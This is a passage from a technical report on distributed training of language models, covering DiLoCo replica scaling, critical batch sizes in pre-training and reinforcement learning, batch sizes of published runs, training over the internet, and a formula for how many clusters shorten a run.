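The scores show no clear trend up to 8 replicas, but the image score drops at 16. Longer training seems to help. With 8 replicas and 1.3 trillion tokens, the model scored 64.9 on text and 52.1 on images, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 for data-parallel training. Eight replicas also roughly matched data-parallel training in models with 5 and 9 billion parameters.

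The 16-replica result depended on averaging the lengths and directions of the replicas' differences separately, which keeps the combined update at full length. The differences were almost at right angles to one another, so they partly cancelled under plain averaging. The plain average of M such differences, each of length ℓ, has a length of only about ℓ/√M, or a quarter of ℓ for 16 replicas. With plain averaging, 16 replicas scored only 52.7 on text and 28.2 on images.

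Near-right angles also suggest that 16 replicas had not exhausted the benefit of averaging. If every pair of differences has a cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their plain average is

ℓ²(c + (1 − c)/M).

The first term is the movement the replicas have in common and the second is noise. They are equal when M = (1 − c)/c, which is the replica counterpart of the gradient noise scale. This is 19 replicas for c = 0.05 and 99 for c = 0.01, so a smaller c leaves more room to reduce noise by adding replicas. But c depends on the local batch and on H, and reducing the noise in the average may not reduce the number of steps proportionately.

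One experiment did use extra replicas to shorten a run. The researchers kept the total number of tokens fixed and raised the number of replicas from 4 to as many as 16 for half of the computation. With 16 replicas, training took 62% of the original time, close to the 62.5% expected from perfect scaling, and the scores barely changed. However, a data-parallel run with the same increases in batch size did not lose quality either. The batches were evidently still below the limit for ordinary data-parallel training, so the experiment does not show that DiLoCo can exceed that limit.

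Distance matters little for this method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with 8 replicas across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

None of the experiments described here used more than 16 replicas, and results were usually worse with 16 than with 8. Charles and colleagues tested up to 8, and only 4 with their two largest models. A run split among hundreds or thousands of sub-threshold clusters would need far more replicas than have been tested in these experiments, unless groups of clusters worked together as one replica.

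### What theory proves about local steps

Most proofs concern local gradient descent, a simpler method related to DiLoCo in which each machine takes plain gradient steps before they all average their parameters. The natural comparison is with large-batch training that uses the same number of exchanges. In each round of large-batch training, the machines compute all their gradients at the same parameters, pool them and take a single step.

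*The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error that remains after R rounds in which each of M machines computes K gradients. Up to a constant factor, the error is at least

βr²/R² + σr/√(MKR).

Here β is the greatest curvature of the loss, r is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, and σ measures the noise in a single gradient. The bound covers a broad class of algorithms on the hardest problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, when the machines hold different data.

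Adding machines shrinks only the second term, which halves when the number of machines quadruples. The first term depends only on the number of rounds, so taking more local steps per round does not reduce it. Large-batch training with a suitable form of momentum achieves the bound, so no method that takes local steps can do better in the worst case on this class of problems.

Results are more favourable when all machines draw on the same data, as DiLoCo's replicas roughly do. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (Woodworth, 2021) gave the first guarantees that local gradient descent can beat simple baselines, but also showed that it is not optimal in general. *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication* (2021) established what the best method can achieve in this setting, up to a logarithmic factor. The optimal methods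 are simple variants of ordinary gradient descent.

Training a language model is not a convex problem, and in practice local steps do much better than the worst case. The DiLoCo run that trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 16 replicas had about 2,400 rounds of 126 million tokens each. The *Power Lines* formula gives a critical batch size of about 19 million tokens for the run's total data. Under the trade-off formula, ordinary training with batches of 126 million tokens would need more than seven times the minimum data. The DiLoCo run used the same data as data-parallel AdamW, and its loss was at most 1% higher.

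In local-update training, the number of tokens processed between exchanges can far exceed the critical batch size, because the replicas do useful sequential work in the meantime. The number of tokens processed in each inner step, summed over all replicas, still has a separate limit.

### Experts trained separately

A developer can avoid a shared batch altogether by training separate models and combining them at the end. In Branch-Train-Merge, developers first train one model in the ordinary way, then give copies of it to different groups of machines. Each group trains its copy on a different kind of text, such as scientific papers or computer code, without exchanging anything with the other groups, and the copy comes to specialise in that subject.

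Since each expert has its own batches and takes its own steps, the critical batch size applies to each expert separately. A hundred clusters could train a hundred experts without any expert's batch exceeding it. This independence is also the main drawback, because an expert learns nothing from the data the others train on.

The results of Charles and colleagues give an idea of how much this could raise the loss. Their data-parallel model with 2.4 billion parameters used about 19 times as much compute as the one with 550 million. The larger model reached a loss of 2.326, and the smaller model's loss was 14% higher, at 2.653. If 19 clusters divided the larger run's compute and each trained its own model, each model would end up near the higher loss on general text. Combining the models would have to make up most of that 14%, whereas the penalty for 16 replicas that synchronise every 30 steps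 was about 2% to 5%. Specialisation should narrow the gap on text that matches an expert's subject, but it helps less with questions that draw on several subjects.

Each way of combining the experts has a drawback. Averaging their predictions means running several models for every token. Averaging their parameters gives a single model, but amounts to DiLoCo with one exchange at the end, and the experiments with H = 1,000 suggest that quality falls when copies train separately for long periods. Developers can also join the experts into a mixture-of-experts model and train it further so that it learns which expert to use for each token. This last stage is ordinary joint training with a shared batch, so the critical batch size limits how far it can be split.

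## Experiments in reinforcement learning

After pre-training on existing text, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. This phase takes a growing share of computation. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The batch limits from pre-training do not carry over directly, because the model generates its own training data and a score carries much less information than a passage of text.

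### Attempts, rounds and steps

In each round of reinforcement learning, the current model generates attempts at a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems. A program scores every attempt, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimizer then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely and those of low-scoring attempts less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

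The attempts in a round do not depend on one another, so many clusters can generate them at once. The training steps still have to run in sequence, as in pre-training.

Researchers usually count the batch in attempts, so a round with P prompts and G attempts at each has a batch of P × G. Some developers use the whole batch for a single step, while others divide it among several. With 512 prompts, 8 attempts at each and 8 steps per round, the batch is 4,096 attempts and each step uses 512 of them. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes such batches as much smaller than those in pre-training. But an attempt can be thousands of tokens long, and 8,192 attempts averaging 5,000 tokens come to 41 million tokens, which would be a large batch in pre-training too.

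A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. It gives attempt i the credit

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r_i is the attempt's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

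### Why scores give noisy gradients

In pre-training, every token provides its own prediction error, but in reinforcement learning thousands of tokens may share a single score. GRPO gives them all the same credit, including those that made no difference to the result. McCandlish and colleagues expected sparse rewards and long tasks to raise the noise scale for this reason.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a bound for a simple version of the method. The gradient from one attempt with H actions is

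g = r(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H),

where r is the score and s_t is the gradient of the log-probability of action t. For a language model, each token is an action. The terms s_t are uncorrelated, so if each has an average squared length of at most C, their sum has an average squared length of at most CH. A score between 0 and 1 cannot increase that. The noise scale is therefore at most

CH/|G|² − 1,

where G is the true gradient. If G does not shrink as tasks get longer, this bound grows in proportion to their length. In two simulated control tasks, going from 5 actions to 200 raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 attempts for a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot.

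Large batches also help when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance.

In the 2018 experiments, the critical batch size averaged 400 to 8,000 frames for simple Atari games, far below the 3 million for one-against-one Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that training with batches of 983,000 time steps reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast as training with batches of 123,000. Under the trade-off formula, that speedup implies a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps early in training, though the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each batch size. None of these numbers can be converted into attempts by a language model, because a frame is one moment of a game.

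### Batches that preserve progress per attempt

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO with 8 attempts per prompt and one step per round. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what it took to reach about 77% on problems from a mathematics competition at each batch size, using the same chips throughout.

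| Batch, in attempts | Steps | Attempts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Each doubling of the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 attempts halved the number of steps. With batches of 16,384, the model needed 60% more attempts in total. The true increase may be smaller, because the researchers tested accuracy only at intervals and this run had already reached 79.6% at the test used for the comparison. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 without retuning the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts.

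A second set of runs used a different model and PPO, a method described below, with one attempt per prompt. Batches of 256 to 2,048 attempts preserved progress, but a batch of 4,096 did not. In the GRPO runs, 8 or 16 attempts per prompt gave similar results when the total batch size was the same. Khatri and colleagues found the same for 8 to 32 attempts per prompt.

The two largest batches took longest because the number of chips was fixed. A developer could instead add clusters as the batch grows. If each step still took about six minutes, as it did with a batch of 1,024, the run would last 90 minutes with batches of 8,192 and 36 minutes with batches of 32,768. Four times as many clusters would therefore shorten the run by 60%.

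Fitting the trade-off formula to those two runs gives a minimum of 3 steps and a B_crit of about 33,000 attempts. The estimate is crude because two runs are too few to test the formula and the larger batch took only six steps.

### Several steps per round

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so many developers take several steps on each round's attempts. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GRPO, mostly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts, took eight steps per round in most runs, and again scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

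Larger batches made less progress per attempt. A batch of 4,096 needed 1.4 times as many attempts as a batch of 512 to reach 15% accuracy at the lowest learning rates, and 2.3 times as many at learning rates ten times higher. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger batch needed twice as many attempts as the smaller one, but this comparison used only one run per batch size.

The researchers explain this by the length of the steps. Under the square-root rule, a large batch takes fewer but longer steps, and the expected movement per attempt stays the same. Longer steps lose more of their progress to curvature. The number of attempts needed is then approximately

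N = N_min(1 + B/B*), with B* = μ(2σ|G|²/(κGᵀHG) − B_noise).

Here μ is the number of steps per round, σ² is the total variance of the gradient from one attempt, and κ is the learning rate divided by the square root of the number of attempts per step. H is the Hessian, as before. A higher learning rate raises κ and so lowers B*, the implied critical batch size.

B* was about 9,300 attempts at the lowest learning rates and fell to about 4,000 and then 1,900 as the learning rate rose tenfold. The simple noise scale was above 60,000 attempts, so a developer who relied on it would greatly overestimate the largest efficient batch. In most of the language-model pre-training experiments, relying on it would have led to an underestimate.

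However, B* describes a batch size under a fixed rule for the learning rate, while the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for every batch size. B* fell because the small batch sped up more than the large one, which also became faster. The batch of 4,096 reached 15% accuracy after about 30,000 attempts at the lowest learning rate and about 14,000 at the highest. Even at the highest rates, the larger batch needed only about 29% as many rounds as the smaller one. B* therefore probably underestimates how many clusters would be useful.

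With one step per round, the larger batch still needed 20–45% more attempts. This seems to conflict with the flat range that Li, Wang and colleagues found, but they compared their runs about every 40,000 attempts, which is too coarse to reliably detect a gap of that size.

High learning rates can also make training collapse. GRPO normally limits this by clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has already changed too much in the favoured direction. Without clipping, runs with batches of 512 and 4,096 both collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts, although the larger-batch run took far fewer steps. With clipping, larger-batch runs at the learning rates the rule assigned did not collapse within the budget of 98,304 attempts. The researchers suggest starting with small batches and switching to large ones before a collapse. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*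 also recommends small batches while the model's behaviour is changing quickly.

As in pre-training, increasing the batch size partway through training saves data more than time. In experiments by Li, Quan and colleagues, a run that started with batches of 512 attempts and switched to 4,096 after 24,600 attempts came close to the accuracy of the best fixed batch size. But it took 66 rounds, whereas using batches of 4,096 throughout would have taken 24.

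### Large batches in longer runs

These experiments stop early, which may make small batches look better than they would in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for much longer and fitted a curve of accuracy against compute for each batch size. The curves level off at 60.5% for batches of 512 attempts, 61.0% for 768 and 64.5% for 2,048. The largest batch improved much more slowly at first, needing about 10,900 GPU-hours to reach half of its eventual gain, compared with 2,500 to 2,800 for the others. Khatri and colleagues give only one learning rate for these runs. If they did not raise it for the largest batch, that would explain some of the slow start.

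If these curves are right, training with the two smaller batches would never reach 63%, however many steps it ran. The critical batch size for such a target would then be higher than an estimate from a short run. The ceilings differ by 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the researchers' 2-point margin of error, so the evidence is fairly good, although it rests on few runs.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) also found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that larger budgets favour larger batches, up to a point. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and varied the number of attempts per problem. With 32 problems per batch, the best number rose with the budget and then levelled off. Even at the largest budgets, 512 attempts per problem (16,384 per batch) did better than 2,048 per problem. Because the comparison holds the total number of attempts constant, it shows where large batches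 become wasteful but not whether they would still save training steps.

### How a critic changes the batch needed

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partly finished attempt. PPO can estimate how much a token helped by comparing the critic's predictions before and after it. This reduces noise in the gradient, but the critic's errors can push the gradient in a consistently wrong direction.

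Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off with the expected cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one:

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here ν is the noise scale, and c measures how accurate the estimate's direction would be with an unlimited batch. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot improve c. If PPO had c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO had c = 1 and ν = 2,000, PPO would be more accurate for batches below about 2,200 attempts and GRPO would be more accurate above that.

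Training results followed this pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 attempts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. With a 4-billion-parameter model on computer terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

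Every terminal run took 200 steps, so these results also show how far a critic can replace extra attempts. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 and used about a quarter of the GPU time. A developer with few clusters gains most from a critic, while one with many clusters can drop it and use larger batches with little loss of quality.

### Dividing the work among clusters

Generation takes most of the computation. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate attempts and 16 to train. In the terminal experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time. A cluster that only generates receives new parameters and returns text, without exchanging gradients. It also needs less memory, because it stores no gradients or optimizer state. Sixteen H100s can hold a model with 405 billion parameters for generation, which takes 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter,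 but they have far too little memory to train it.

Generation still becomes less efficient when each cluster has only a small share of the attempts. The chips read the model's parameters from memory each time they add a token to every attempt, and the read takes about as long for a few attempts as for many. In the PPO experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, the same hardware collected 256 attempts in 39 seconds and 1,024 in 68 seconds. Dividing 1,024 attempts among four such clusters would therefore cut the time by only 43%.

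If each cluster generated 256 attempts per step, then based on the GRPO results, training could use 32 clusters with no measured loss of efficiency and about 128 at the estimated B_crit. Larger models and harder tasks could raise these numbers, since longer attempts and rarer successes make gradients noisier. But the experiments that compare batch sizes are too small to support a scaling law like the one for pre-training. They use models with at most 30 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and many runs lasted fewer than 200 steps.

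Long attempts set a separate limit on speed, because a model generates the tokens of an attempt one after another. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes almost 11 minutes, however many clusters take part. Khatri and colleagues reduce the waiting, without harming results, by letting training run up to eight steps ahead of generation. Their longest run took 7,400 steps. If every step had to wait for new attempts of 32,000 tokens at that speed, a run of this length would take at least 55 days. It would take about 7 days if training could stay eight steps ahead.

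## Batch sizes and replica counts in real training runs

The laws for the critical batch size come from runs with about a hundredth as much data as the largest training runs. Some developers of large models have published their batch sizes, which offer a rough check on extrapolating the laws to that scale.

The table compares those batch sizes with the limits that the laws give for the same amount of data. Batch sizes and limits are in millions of tokens. The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B come from OpenAI's and Meta's own reports. The batch size for DeepSeek-V3 comes from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by the research institute Epoch AI, and those for DeepSeek-V3's successors come from the company's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last row is a mixture-of-experts run from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*.

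| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Data, in trillions of tokens | Largest batch | Steps | B_20 from Zhang and colleagues | B_crit from *Power Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 | 3.2 | 94,000 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 | 16.8 | 1,100,000 | 28 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 | 63 | 235,000 | 28 | 117 |
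| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 | 75.5 | 424,000 | 40 | 167 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 | 94.4 | 350,000 | 40 | 169 |
| Olmo-core run (2026) | 23 billion (3.2 billion) | 2.1 | 25 | at least 170,000 | 11 | 47 |

All these runs started with smaller batches and enlarged them. The step counts for Llama 3.1 and the Olmo-core run account for this. The other counts are the data divided by the largest batch, so they are minimums.

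Between GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the training data grew 110-fold and the batch size about 30-fold, so the number of steps rose less than fourfold. GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 stayed below B_20. The DeepSeek models used batches about twice B_20, or roughly half of B_crit, and no run in the table exceeded B_crit. The leading closed models are not in the table and may well use larger batches.

This fits the laws, but it would also fit a much higher limit. The DeepSeek runs are better evidence against a much lower limit. If the limit were 16.8 million tokens, where Merrill and colleagues' measurements levelled off, a batch of 94.4 million would need 6.6 times the minimum data. A company paying for a run of 33 trillion tokens would be unlikely to accept that much waste. DeepSeek also trained V4 mostly with Muon, which probably tolerates larger batches than AdamW, the optimizer used in the runs the laws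 are based on.

The comparison slightly overstates B_crit for the runs with large batches, because the laws use the amount of data a small-batch run would need, while the table uses the larger amount these runs actually used. For DeepSeek-V3, solving the *Power Lines* law and the trade-off formula together gives a minimum of 8.8 trillion tokens and a B_crit of 92 million tokens. The run therefore took about 2.5 times the minimum number of steps, so larger batches could have shortened it by at most 60%, however many machines DeepSeek had added.

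### Why a chosen batch is not a measured limit

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on almost the same amount of data, but DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was nearly four times the size of Llama's. The laws predict about the same critical batch size for both runs, so other factors must explain most of the difference.

The number of chips can push the batch size up even when the developer would prefer smaller batches to use data more efficiently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training across several sites, reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s at 38–43% of their top speed. A batch of 16.8 million tokens gives each of those chips about 1,000 tokens per step. With a much smaller batch, the chips would probably have spent more time waiting for one another.

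Convention also affects batch size. AMD's Instella-MoE trained on 7.1 trillion tokens, less than half of Llama's total, but used the same batch of 16.8 million tokens, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). That is 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens each, a power of two. The Japanese project LLM-jp trained two models on identical data, one with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives batches of 512 passages for the smaller model and 1,024 for the larger over the first 6.3 trillion tokens, so the smaller model took twice as many steps over that stretch. Both used batches of 2,048 passages for the remaining 4.2 trillion tokens.

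A run may also use its largest batch for only part of training. The Olmo-core run went through seven batch sizes, from 1 million to 25 million tokens, and used the largest for only the last third of its data. Training with the largest batch throughout would have taken about 82,000 steps, less than half the actual number.

The effect of training stability on the choice of batch size is harder to isolate. A larger batch usually calls for a higher learning rate, which can destabilise training. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with a larger batch than V4-Flash but a lower peak learning rate (2.0 × 10⁻⁴ versus 2.7 × 10⁻⁴). Both runs had sudden jumps in the loss, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers, not to the batch size. Even so, a developer who has just stabilised a run of this size has little reason to try doubling the batch.

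A disclosed batch size therefore shows that training works at that size, but not how much larger the batch could have been. The amount of data the run wasted is also unknown, since nobody trained the same model with a smaller batch.

### Pre-training over the internet

A few groups have trained language models on machines in different places, connected by ordinary internet links. These runs show how many replicas have worked together outside a data centre.

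| Run | Parameters | Data, in trillions of tokens | Computation, in FLOP | Replicas at once | Time between exchanges | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 | 38 minutes | 1.7 to 7.8 minutes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 | 20 minutes | 70 seconds |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Thirty contributors supplied machines with eight H100s each, and each machine held one replica. The replicas took 100 steps between exchanges and sent their updates as 8-bit numbers. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread over three continents.

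The run lasted 42 days. It was 80% complete at about step 74,700, which implies some 93,000 steps in all. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, the steps would take 25 days, and slow global exchanges would add about 5. Interruptions probably took up much of the remaining 12 or so days. Training stopped for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new machine downloaded the model, and 4 of 12 machines once dropped out together, so the team had to go back to a saved version.

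INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Meta's first Llama models, trained on the same number of tokens in data centres, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored lower than both. The training data differed, so we can't tell from these scores how much the distributed method hurt performance.

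Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used about eight times as much computation, in an open run that anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Replicas took 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in their updates, at 2 bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This cut the traffic more than 146-fold, so participants spent about 94.5% of the time computing, even with upload speeds of 110 megabits per second.

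At least 70 participants contributed during the run. About 24 submitted updates in a typical round, but the organisers capped the number used at 20, and the average used was 16.9. The system left out roughly 30% of submissions because they were over the cap, looked poor or failed its checks. The computation in the table doesn't include that discarded work.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) says people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024. That is a good result for training over slow links, although better training data may account for some of it. By contrast, Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on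 MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' comparison, about the same as guessing.

Neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B came near the batch limit. INTELLECT-1's step count implies an average combined batch of about 11 million tokens. Each Covenant participant used 393,000 tokens per step, or 7.9 million for 20 participants. For training on a trillion tokens, the laws give a B_20 of about 8 million and a B_crit of 34 to 39 million. Both runs could have used more replicas before the batch limit became severe, but they don't show whether infrequent exchanges would have worked as well with more replicas.

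### Splitting the model as well as the batch

In both runs, every participant had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, which describes distributed pre-training at 100-billion-parameter scale, criticises this approach because the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. It puts Covenant-72B's hardware cost at about $50 an hour per participant, which few people could afford.

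Pluralis Research avoided the problem by dividing its model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Each machine held one stage and passed its results to a machine holding the next. Machines with the same stage averaged a small fraction of their parameters while training continued.

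The run therefore had far fewer replicas than its 330 machines. Even if all the machines had been present at once and evenly divided, each stage would have had about 47 copies. The true number was probably lower, since machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as an H100 data centre would have, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. Avraham and colleagues argue that slow links would be less of a problem for larger models, because computation grows faster than the traffic between stages. But they also note that the need for the copies to converge limits the number of replicas at any model size.

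### Reinforcement learning with hundreds of machines

Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2, involved far more machines, over 800 by Epoch AI's count. But these machines only generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while a single trusted cluster did all the training.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and the training cluster took eight steps of 512 attempts. Sending the updated model to the other machines took 14 minutes on average, so to avoid waiting, they worked with a version at least two rounds old. In a test with a much smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

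The outside machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, partly because the system discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score and generated more until the batch was full. If all 800 machines had worked at once, each would have supplied only about five of the attempts used in a round. More machines could have filled each batch sooner, but the rounds would not have become much shorter because the training cluster already needed 21 to 22 minutes for each one.

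The model improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and on a programming test from 66.1% to 67.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that hundreds of machines can share the work of generating attempts, but it is not evidence about how many replicas can share a gradient.

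### How far distributed runs are behind

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 80 times as much as training Covenant-72B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap to the largest closed models is wider. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4.

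The computation used in distributed training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs of any kind. Epoch AI calculates that distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that they will do so this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Covenant-72B appeared about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished and used eight times as much computation, which is a little under fivefold a year. Growth may therefore already have slowed, but two runs are too few to establish a trend.

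The number of replicas has grown from 14 to 20, much less than the computation has. Most of the increase in computation came from faster chips and longer training. A run on a thousand clusters would need 50 times as many replicas as Covenant-72B, unless several clusters shared each replica.

With that many clusters, failures would be routine. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s would have nearly as many chips, so at the same failure rate some cluster would drop out about as often. Dropouts need not stop the run, since Pluralis-8B lost a machine about every 95 minutes and kept training. However, Pluralis ran some of the machines itself, and in tests with a smaller model, training worsened when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

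The loss of quality is harder to predict. Epoch AI interprets the DiLoCo experiments by Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 replicas, it estimates that training would need six times as much computation as a centralised run to reach the same result. Charles and colleagues' scaling law implies a 20% loss of computation at eight replicas for their largest model, and the same extrapolation from that figure would give a factor of 2.7. Both estimates assume that a trend measured up to eight replicas holds over a further thousandfold increase, and no run has come close to testing that.

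## Estimating when extra clusters stop shortening a run

The critical batch size determines how many steps a run needs, but the number of clusters worth using also depends on how long each step takes, and therefore on the links between clusters. The estimate below combines the number of steps and the time per step. It is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the clusters combine their gradients after every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training. It also assumes that the clusters are identical and never fail, and that the developer has tuned the learning rate for every batch size, so a real run of this kind would take longer.

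### A formula for training time

Suppose n clusters each hold one replica, and a cluster takes τ seconds to process one token. Its share of the batch is B/n tokens, which takes Bτ/n seconds. The clusters then need t seconds to exchange their gradients. With the number of steps from the trade-off formula, the training time is

T = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)(Bτ/n + t).

A larger batch means fewer steps but makes each one longer. Multiplying out the brackets gives

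T = S_min(t + B_crit τ/n + Bτ/n + B_crit t/B).

Only the last two terms depend on B. One grows with the batch and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at B = √(B_crit t n/τ). With that batch size, the training time becomes

T = S_min(√t + √(B_crit τ/n))².

Adding clusters shrinks only the second square root. With unlimited clusters the time falls to a floor of S_min × t, because the run still needs S_min steps and every step ends with an exchange.

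The two square roots are equal when n = B_crit τ/t, which is a natural turning point. At that point, the best batch size is B_crit, and the run takes four times as long as the floor. Each cluster spends half its time waiting for exchanges, and the run processes twice the minimum data, so each cluster does a quarter as much useful work as it would alone.

Faster chips do not raise the turning point, because doubling every cluster's speed halves both τ and the number of useful clusters, leaving their total computing power unchanged. A larger model takes longer to process a token and to exchange gradients. If both times grow in proportion to the model's size, the turning point stays the same but the floor rises.

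*Power Lines* uses a simpler model, in which training time is proportional to total computation divided by batch size. This is equivalent to adding machines in proportion to batch size and ignoring the time they spend exchanging data. The model matched measured running times well, but those runs had no slow links between clusters.

### A run with 70 billion parameters

Suppose a developer wants to train a 70-billion-parameter model to the level it would reach with 15 trillion tokens of efficient small-batch training. Each cluster has 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training on one token takes 6 × 70 billion operations, so a cluster processes about 15,000 tokens per second and would need about 32 years to finish the run alone.

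Zhang and colleagues' law, with the factor of five between B_20 and B_crit, gives a B_crit of about 138 million tokens. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by this gives an S_min of about 108,500 steps.

The synchronisation time depends on the speed of the links and on how much data the clusters exchange. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that when many machines add up their gradients, each has to receive about two numbers per parameter. For this model at 16 bits per number, that is 2.2 trillion bits per step, which takes 10 seconds at about 220 gigabits per second, 90 seconds at 25 and 600 seconds at 3.7. With compression, Covenant-72B, a model of about the same size, needed only 70 seconds per exchange over much slower links.

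The table gives the training time in days for these three synchronisation times.

| Clusters | t = 10 seconds | t = 90 seconds | t = 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,410 | 1,990 | 3,770 |
| 100 | 204 | 457 | 1,460 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 197 | 951 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 137 | 813 |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 12.5 | 113 | 753 |

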